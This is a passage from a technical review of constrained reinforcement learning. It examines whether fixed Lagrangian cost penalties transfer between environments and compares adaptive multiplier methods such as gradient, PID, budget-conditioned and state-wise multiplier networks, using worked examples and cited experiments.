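| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.0% | 220.9 | 220.8 |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 21.0% | 17.4% | 289.0 | 274.4 |

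The upper limit varies by a factor of 30. Differences in units cannot explain this, because the rule compares each agent's reward with its own reward at λ = 0, and the predicted costs are already scaled for each environment. So rescaling reward and cost is not enough for a weight to transfer. The limits are rough, however, because neighbouring weights in the sweep differ by a factor of about three.

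The fixed weight slightly reduced violations in every environment, and reward also fell slightly. In PointGoal and HalfCheetah the effect was almost zero. In DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal, goals and hazards were near the centre in the training tasks but near the edge in the new ones. This is a weak test of whether a penalty transfers to changed conditions, because the weights had such small effects.

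The budgets also make the results hard to compare with the theory. Kwon and colleagues drew a new budget for each trial but used the same fixed weight in every trial. In DarkRoom, budgets ranged from 1 to 15 and averaged 8, while the mean cost at λ = 0 was 3.64. The other environments show the same pattern. At a typical budget, the agents were already within the limit on average, so the violations came from individual costly episodes or from trials with small budgets.

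In an exactly solved CMDP, raising the weight λ never raises the expected cost. In PointGoal and CarGoal, however, a larger λ sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget. The theory does not apply here, partly because this share is not the expected cost, but more directly because the network predicts only immediate cost, and an action with a low immediate cost can lead to a state where later costs are higher. Kwon and colleagues prove that a higher λ cannot raise the predicted cost of the next step when the history is the same, but this does not extend to the cost of a whole episode.

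They also adjusted λ after each episode on the new tasks. This lowered mean cost in four environments compared with the fixed weight, but increased both cost and reward in Ant. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of adjustment, because the adjusted weight also reached higher values than the fixed one in three of the environments. They did not test a fixed weight equal to the average adjusted weight.

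The paper also includes two other methods that apply a penalty during training. Both update their parameters on each new task, and both used a weight of 1 in every environment. In the running tasks, the method with a plain cost penalty had a negative reward and a cost below 1, although budgets went up to 15. The other, SafeMeta, had a reward of about 210 and a cost of about 2.5. These results come from a preliminary study with a different set-up, but they suggest that a weight's effect can depend on the training algorithm as well as the environment.

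### Evidence from supervised learning

Supervised learning is a simpler setting, since a network that learns from a fixed dataset has no transition dynamics, discount factor or starting state. Ramirez and colleagues report two supervised experiments, each of which varies only the penalty coefficient on a single task.

In one experiment, a neural network was trained under the requirement that at least half of its parameters be zero. The search for a fixed penalty coefficient started with one value that left 25% of the parameters non-zero and another that left 85%, then repeatedly tried a value between the two that bracketed the target. It took seven training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. In a timing test, one run with a fixed penalty took 8.17 minutes, so seven would take about 57 minutes. A run that adjusted the coefficient during training took 8.30 minutes and can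 reach the target without a search.

The other experiment was a two-class classification task in which the model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and it was only 54% at a coefficient of 1. The next coefficient, 2.15, and all larger ones raised it to 75% or more.

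They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier that changed during training. Fifteen reached the target, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. At the target, the model was 84% accurate, while the fixed coefficient that came closest gave 74%.

A finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable coefficient, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment does not rule out a fixed penalty that works. It does show that most of a wide search range can be useless, because the outcome barely changes over several orders of magnitude and then changes sharply between two neighbouring values. An error in the coefficient changes the target of training, while an error in the step size mainly affects how quickly training reaches it.

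Neither experiment tests whether a coefficient transfers from one task to another. Ramirez and colleagues argue that coefficients rarely transfer, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it.

### What differs between the tasks

Circle1 and Push1 have different reward functions and layouts. The robot also meets different obstacles, which changes the dynamics, and starts in different surroundings. Each of these differences can change λ*, so when the selected weight differs between the two tasks, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributes. Only the discount factor can be ruled out as a cause, because Spoor and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for both reward and cost in every task of their sweep. Their results therefore do not show how the weight depends on γ.

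The budget is the only ingredient that they varied on its own, by changing the cost limit within a task.

PointGoal and CarGoal come closest to a test of the dynamics. In the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, both environments use 128 training layouts drawn in the same way, the same range of budgets and the same episode length, but a different robot. The upper limit on λ was 30 for the point robot and 10 for the car, but these values are adjacent in the sweep, so the true difference could be small. Each robot also had its own trained network, cost scaling and controller in the training data, so the quality of learning differed along with the dynamics. At λ = 0, the car reached the goal in 51% of the final episodes and the point robot in only 16%.

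No one seems to have published an experiment that changes just one of the dynamics, the discount factor or the starting distribution and then searches again for the best fixed penalty for a trained agent. Tercan and Ozay varied only the starting distribution in their water pendulum problem, but they solved it by linear programming and tested whole policies, not penalty weights.

Such an experiment would need 1,250 training runs to cover five levels of friction on one task if it matched the scale of the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, which needed 250 runs per task. Imperfect training would also complicate the results, because a change in friction or in γ can make a task harder to learn as well as change λ*. One way to separate the two effects is to use a problem small enough to solve exactly. The experimenter would then know λ* for each version and could measure how far the weight selected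 for the trained agents is from it.

The same gap exists for language models. When developers fine-tune a model to be helpful while keeping the expected cost of unsafe answers within a budget, each prompt acts as a starting state and the mix of prompts as the starting distribution. Ramirez and colleagues cite the use of safety thresholds in language-model training but do not test a language model. There also seem to be no experiments that change only the mix of prompts and then search again for the best penalty.

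If a developer kept the old weight, a new mix of prompts could push the average cost over the budget, as in the example with starts A and B. Suppose that at this weight the model's expected cost is 0.01 on ordinary prompts and 0.2 on borderline ones, and the budget is 0.03. If 10% of prompts are borderline, the average cost is 0.029, just within the budget. If the share rises to 30%, the average rises to 0.067, more than twice the budget. This assumes that the model's behaviour on each kind of prompt stays the same. Retraining on the new mix would give the model more practice on borderline prompts, which could raise or lower its cost on them.

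## Methods that re-fit the multiplier or condition on it

A designer who does not know the optimal multiplier λ* for a new environment can set the budget instead and let an update rule adjust the multiplier based on the costs the agent incurs. Most such rules run only during training. Other methods keep adjusting the multiplier after training, give the policy the budget as an input, or learn a separate multiplier for each state.

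### The gradient update

The standard rule, which OmniSafe uses, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η > 0 is a step size and J_c is the measured cost of the current policy. If that policy is optimal for the penalised problem, d − J_c is the slope of the dual function, so the rule is gradient descent on the dual function. It alternates with policy training: the agent trains on r − λc for a while, the designer's software measures its cost, and the weight moves.

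In the example with rest, walk and run and a budget of 2, suppose that λ starts at 0, η = 0.3, and the agent always finds the best option for the current λ. At first it runs, at a cost of 3, so each update adds 0.3 to λ. After four updates, λ is 1.2 and the agent walks, at a cost of 1. This lowers λ to 0.9, so the agent runs again, and it alternates between the two from then on. Its average cost approaches 2, but neither policy has a cost of 2.

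The rule also determines how much excess cost it takes to move the weight. Each unit of excess raises λ by η, so unless the weight reaches zero on the way,

sum of (J_c − d) over all updates = (final λ − initial λ)/η.

In the example with starts A and B, a weight of 2 is correct when 30% of episodes begin in A. If that share rises to 50%, λ* becomes 4, and at the old weight the agent's cost is 0.5 against a budget of 0.3. With η = 0.1, each update adds only 0.02 to the weight, so the agent stays over budget for 100 updates. With η = 1, it stays over budget for 10. If λ* falls, the same sum is the total budget the agent leaves unused while the weight comes down.

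Small steps therefore have a drawback, but the convergence proofs require them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that these proofs rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### Oscillation and damping

A policy that learns by gradient steps changes gradually, which adds a second source of oscillation. Let e = J_c − d be the excess cost. Near the optimum, training raises the cost when λ is below λ* and lowers it when λ is above, roughly at a rate

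de/dt = −κ(λ − λ*),

where κ measures how fast the policy learns. The gradient update is dλ/dt = ηe. Together they give

d²e/dt² = −κη e,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the budget. By the time the cost is back at the budget, λ is at its peak and pushes the cost well below it. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in trained agents, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. In the language of control engineering, the gradient update is integral control, because λ is a running total of past errors.

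Their analysis also shows that friction could come from the curvature of the Lagrangian in the policy's parameters, with the amount depending on how strong that curvature is. In a CMDP whose optimal policy has to randomise, the Lagrangian at λ* is flat along the tied mixtures of policies, so it supplies no friction in that direction.

Stooke and colleagues add friction through the multiplier. Their rule is

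λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D),

where I is the running total of e, kept at zero or above, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three coefficients are settings that the designer chooses, and the rule has the name PID, for proportional, integral and derivative control. With K_P = K_D = 0 it reduces to the gradient update.

The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess. In the spring model, it adds −κK_P de/dt to the right-hand side, which acts as friction and eliminates the oscillation if κK_P² ≥ 4K_I. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even while the agent is within budget. In the model, it divides the rate at which the cost rises by 1 + κK_D and has no effect when the cost falls.

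The integral term is still necessary because once the cost has settled at the budget, the other two terms are zero and K_I I has to supply the whole of λ*. A rule with only the proportional term would settle at an excess of λ*/K_P, much like the squared penalty discussed earlier. Damping removes the swings that follow a move from one settled value of λ to another, but the net excess needed to make the move is therefore still the change in λ divided by K_I.

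Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym with coefficients set by hand. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach goals among hazards with a cost limit of 50. With the integral term alone, larger values of K_I made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they vanished, but the robot earned less reward. In a related task, they traced the lower reward to a multiplier that jumped between extremes, which left the robot little chance to learn from the reward. Adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation at moderate values of K_I while reward stayed relatively high. The proportional term also reduced the total excess cost during training over four tasks for every K_I below 0.1.

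### Reward and cost scale

If all rewards become ρ times as large, λ* does too. Stooke and colleagues note that the starting weight and all three coefficients must then grow by the same factor to keep training the same. If the coefficients are left unchanged, the agent has to accumulate ρ times as much excess cost before the weight reaches λ*.

They therefore multiply the cost gradient by ‖∇J_r‖/‖∇J_c‖, the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's. Each gradient gives the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises reward or cost fastest. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training went very differently in the three versions without the rescaling, but the learning curves were nearly identical with it.

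At an optimum where the budget binds and neither gradient is zero, ∇J_r = λ*∇J_c. The ratio of the gradients' lengths is then λ*, so the rescaled multiplier is 1 in any environment. The best policy for any other binding budget also has a rescaled multiplier of 1, so transferring 1 as a fixed weight does not determine which budget the agent meets, and the update rule still has to do that.

### A multiplier computed from the current policy

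Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the running total with a weight computed afresh from the latest batch of episodes. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so minimising it exactly gives either zero or the largest weight allowed, depending on which side of the budget the cost lies. Yu and colleagues add terms that make the answer change continuously. The new weight solves

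λ = β(J_c + m(λ) − d),

with the result limited to a range from 0 to λ_max. Here β is a setting and m(λ) is an average of the episodes' costs that gives more influence to episodes with a high penalised return. If all episodes have the same cost, this becomes λ = β(2J_c − d), so the penalty begins once the cost passes half the budget.

This early response reduced violations during training. On two running tasks with a cost limit of 25, the cost exceeded the limit at 6.7% and 13.0% of training updates, compared with 38.7% and 41.7% under a standard gradient update.

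However, the rule does not accumulate past errors, so nothing forces the cost to settle at the budget. Yu and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the constrained optimum of their entropy-regularised problem if β has a particular value, which depends on λ*. Suppose that all episodes cost the same and that β is right for the old environment, so β = λ*/d. If a change in the environment doubles λ*, the cost settles where β(2J_c − d) equals the new λ*, at 1.5 times the budget. If λ* halves, the cost settles at 0.75 times the budget. A larger β makes violation less likely but leaves more of the budget unused. Yu and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, and their agents usually ended below the limit. In one visual navigation task the cost was 12.8 against a budget of 50, though the reward was still higher than that of the other methods within budget.

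### Freezing the weight after training

All these rules can adjust λ to a change in the budget, the starting distribution, the discount factor or the dynamics, but only while training continues in the changed environment. Once training ends, neither the policy nor the final λ responds to later costs. If the designer uses that λ to train another agent in another environment, it is a fixed penalty, with the same errors as any other.

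The multiplier's last value may be wrong even for the environment it was trained in. In the menu example, the gradient update with η = 0.3 ends at 0.9 or 1.2, depending on when training stops, and an agent trained with the multiplier fixed at either value misses the budget of 2.

### Policies that take the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier λ while the agent is in use. During training, they instead draw λ at random along with the state, and the policy π(a|s,λ) learns to maximise r − λc for whichever λ it receives. One network thus learns to solve many penalised problems.

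In use, the weight starts at zero. The agent acts for T₀ steps, then adjusts the weight by

λ ← max(0, λ + (η/T₀) Σ(c − d)),

where the sum covers those T₀ steps and d is now a limit on average cost per step. If λ rises past a threshold, the agent's behaviour changes at once, because the policy already knows what to do at the new weight.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability one, and that the average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between one step's cost and the limit. The proof assumes that the Slater condition holds and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average cost. A smaller η reduces the loss of reward, but the agent accumulates more excess cost before the weight reaches its working range.

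The guarantee covers the whole run, not any single policy within it. In the monitoring task with two regions and a base, the agent kept switching between staying in a region and returning to the base. None of its policies divided the time correctly, but the average over the run did. If the update stopped, the agent would keep one of these policies and the guarantee would no longer hold. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran a version that retrained the policy alongside the multiplier, with much smaller steps. In that version, the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after the weight had passed its threshold, because it had to relearn its behaviour each time.

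Such a policy can handle a new budget or starting distribution without retraining, because neither appears in the penalised problems it has learned to solve. Only the weight has to change, provided training covered weights as large as the new one. If the discount factor or the dynamics change, the policy for each weight may no longer be optimal at that weight.

Sometimes this does no harm. Suppose the policy learned the original menu, so it runs at weights below 1, walks between 1 and 4, and rests above 4. If every accident becomes three times as likely, walking costs 3. With a limit of 2, the weight climbs to about 4 and the agent alternates between walking and resting. Its average reward is 2.67, the best possible under this limit, although the true λ* is now 1.33.

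The result is worse if only walking becomes more dangerous. Suppose its cost rises to 2.5, while running still costs 3 and the limit is 1.5. The agent again ends up alternating between walking and resting, which meets the limit but earns only 2.4. It should alternate between running and resting, which earns 3, but no weight produces that combination from the old policy. If even the agent's most cautious behaviour now costs more than the limit, the weight rises indefinitely and the violation never ends.

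### Updates between episodes

Kwon and colleagues apply a similar update to a network that learns a new task from its history of interactions. As described in the previous section, a weight λ on the predicted immediate cost makes costly actions less likely. In the adaptive version the weight starts at zero on each new task, and after every episode it changes by

η(episode cost − budget)/B_max,

within a range from 0 to λ_max. B_max is the largest budget used in that environment. They set η equal to λ_max, so a single episode that exceeds its budget by B_max takes the weight from zero to its upper limit. Such a large step is hard to avoid when the agent has only 10 to 50 episodes on each task.

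Compared with the same network at λ = 0, the update lowered the share of episodes over budget in all five environments. The share fell most in CarGoal, from 20.1% to 16.4%, and least in PointGoal, from 13.9% to 13.7%. In Ant it fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger.

Like the fixed weight, the adaptive weight does not estimate λ*. It rises after a high-cost episode and falls again after lower-cost ones. The agent always runs its first episode without a penalty. Kwon and colleagues chose the weight's upper limit, λ_max, on the training tasks, so it may be too low for a task that requires much more caution.

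### Policies that take the budget as an input

A policy can also take the budget as an input. During training it learns a suitable behaviour for each of many budgets, so the designer can later change the budget without adjusting any weight. At every step, the networks of Kwon and colleagues receive the remaining budget, which falls as costs occur.

Such a policy needs training data from a range of budgets. Kwon and colleagues compared training histories in which every task had the largest budget with histories in which the budget varied. For the network without a multiplier, varying the budget in DarkRoom, the grid world, raised the final reward by 0.167 and cut the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. Reward also rose in the other four environments, but cost fell in only one of them.

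Giving a network the budget as an input does not ensure that it stays within the budget. Without a multiplier, the same networks exceeded their budgets in 12% to 36% of episodes. An earlier budget-conditioned network, the Constrained Decision Transformer, did worse in the two running tasks. Its average costs in Kwon and colleagues' implementation were 22.1 and 43.2, although no budget was above 15.

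The right behaviour for a given budget also depends on the rest of the problem. In the example with starts A and B, suppose a policy has learned what to do at an average budget of 0.3 when 10% of episodes begin in A. It always takes the risk in A and takes it with probability 2/9 in B. If the share of A rises to 50%, the designer still enters 0.3, but the average cost is now 0.61. The policy does not correct for this because its budget input has not changed.

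Tracking the remaining budget within each episode makes a policy depend less on the starting distribution, but it encourages the agent to keep every episode within budget, which is stricter than a limit on the average. On the menu with a budget of 2, it would rule out running, as does a steep penalty on each episode's excess.

### Multiplier networks

The methods so far use one multiplier for each budget. A multiplier network instead outputs a weight λ(s) for each state s, which suits a different problem where every state has its own constraint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, require that the agent never enter an unsafe state, whatever state it starts from. An expected-cost budget would allow some unsafe steps as long as the average stayed low enough.

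In the example with two starts, a separate limit of 0.3 for each start fixes the multipliers at 4 in A and 1 in B, whatever the starting probabilities. However, the agent loses the reward it could gain by pooling the budget across starts. A designer who trains a multiplier network for a single expected-cost budget is therefore solving a stricter problem than the budget requires.

In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) trained such a network for a simulated car on a motorway, with a cost that depended on distance and closing speed. When the multiplier λ(s) is zero, the constraint does not bind in state s, and when it is positive and finite, the car is at the boundary of what is safe. If no policy can satisfy the constraint from that state, the multiplier grows without limit, so they treat any value above a threshold as infinite.

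Zhang and colleagues explain why multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers. When the network raises the multiplier in a hazardous state, it also tends to raise it in safe states nearby. When the policy changes, the agent visits different states, so the network can lose the multipliers it had learned for hazards the agent no longer meets. They consider existing remedies such as PID control inadequate because these were designed for single multipliers.

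Their own method adds a squared penalty on violations, which takes effect immediately, much like a proportional term. It also changes how the network learns. For each state, the method computes a target

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) measures the violation that follows from s and ρ is a step size, and then fits the network to these targets. A direct gradient step on the network's parameters would change λ(s) by amounts that depend on the network's structure as well as on the violation. Zhang and colleagues report better safety and reward than earlier methods, along with steadier training.

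After training, λ(s) is a fixed penalty for each state. It may remain valid under a new starting distribution over states seen in training, but new dynamics can make a previously safe state unsafe while its penalty stays at zero.

### Feedback and violation in a new environment

The table compares what each method needs after a change in the environment. "Net excess" is the sum of cost minus budget over all updates.

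| Method | Changes it can absorb without retraining the policy | Feedback it needs | Violation before the weight settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or PID update in training | None; all four with retraining | Rewards, and the average cost of each new policy | Net excess equal to the required rise in λ, divided by η or K_I |
| Weight computed from the current batch (Yu and colleagues) | None; all four with retraining, but the cost may settle off budget | Rewards and costs of whole episodes | Little if β suits the new λ*; otherwise the violation may be permanent |
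| Multiplier as policy input | Budget and start; dynamics only if the learned behaviours still suit | Costs in each period of use | Net excess equal to the required rise in λ, divided by η |
| Update between episodes (Kwon and colleagues) | Budget, and to some extent new layouts or speed limits | Total cost of each episode | At least one episode without a penalty; no guarantee afterwards |
| Budget as policy input | Budget, within the range used in training | Costs so far, if the input is the remaining budget | No weight to settle, so an error persists |
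| Multiplier network | Start, among states seen in training | Long-run cost from each state | Separate for each state, and longest in states the agent rarely visits |

None of the methods can adapt to a new discount factor without retraining, because the optimal behaviour at each weight depends on γ. The designer usually chooses γ, so it rarely changes unnoticed. The dynamics, however, can change without anyone knowing, and the first sign may be a constraint violation. If violations are too harmful to use as feedback, the designer has to re-fit the weight in a simulator or plan for the worst case among the possible dynamics.
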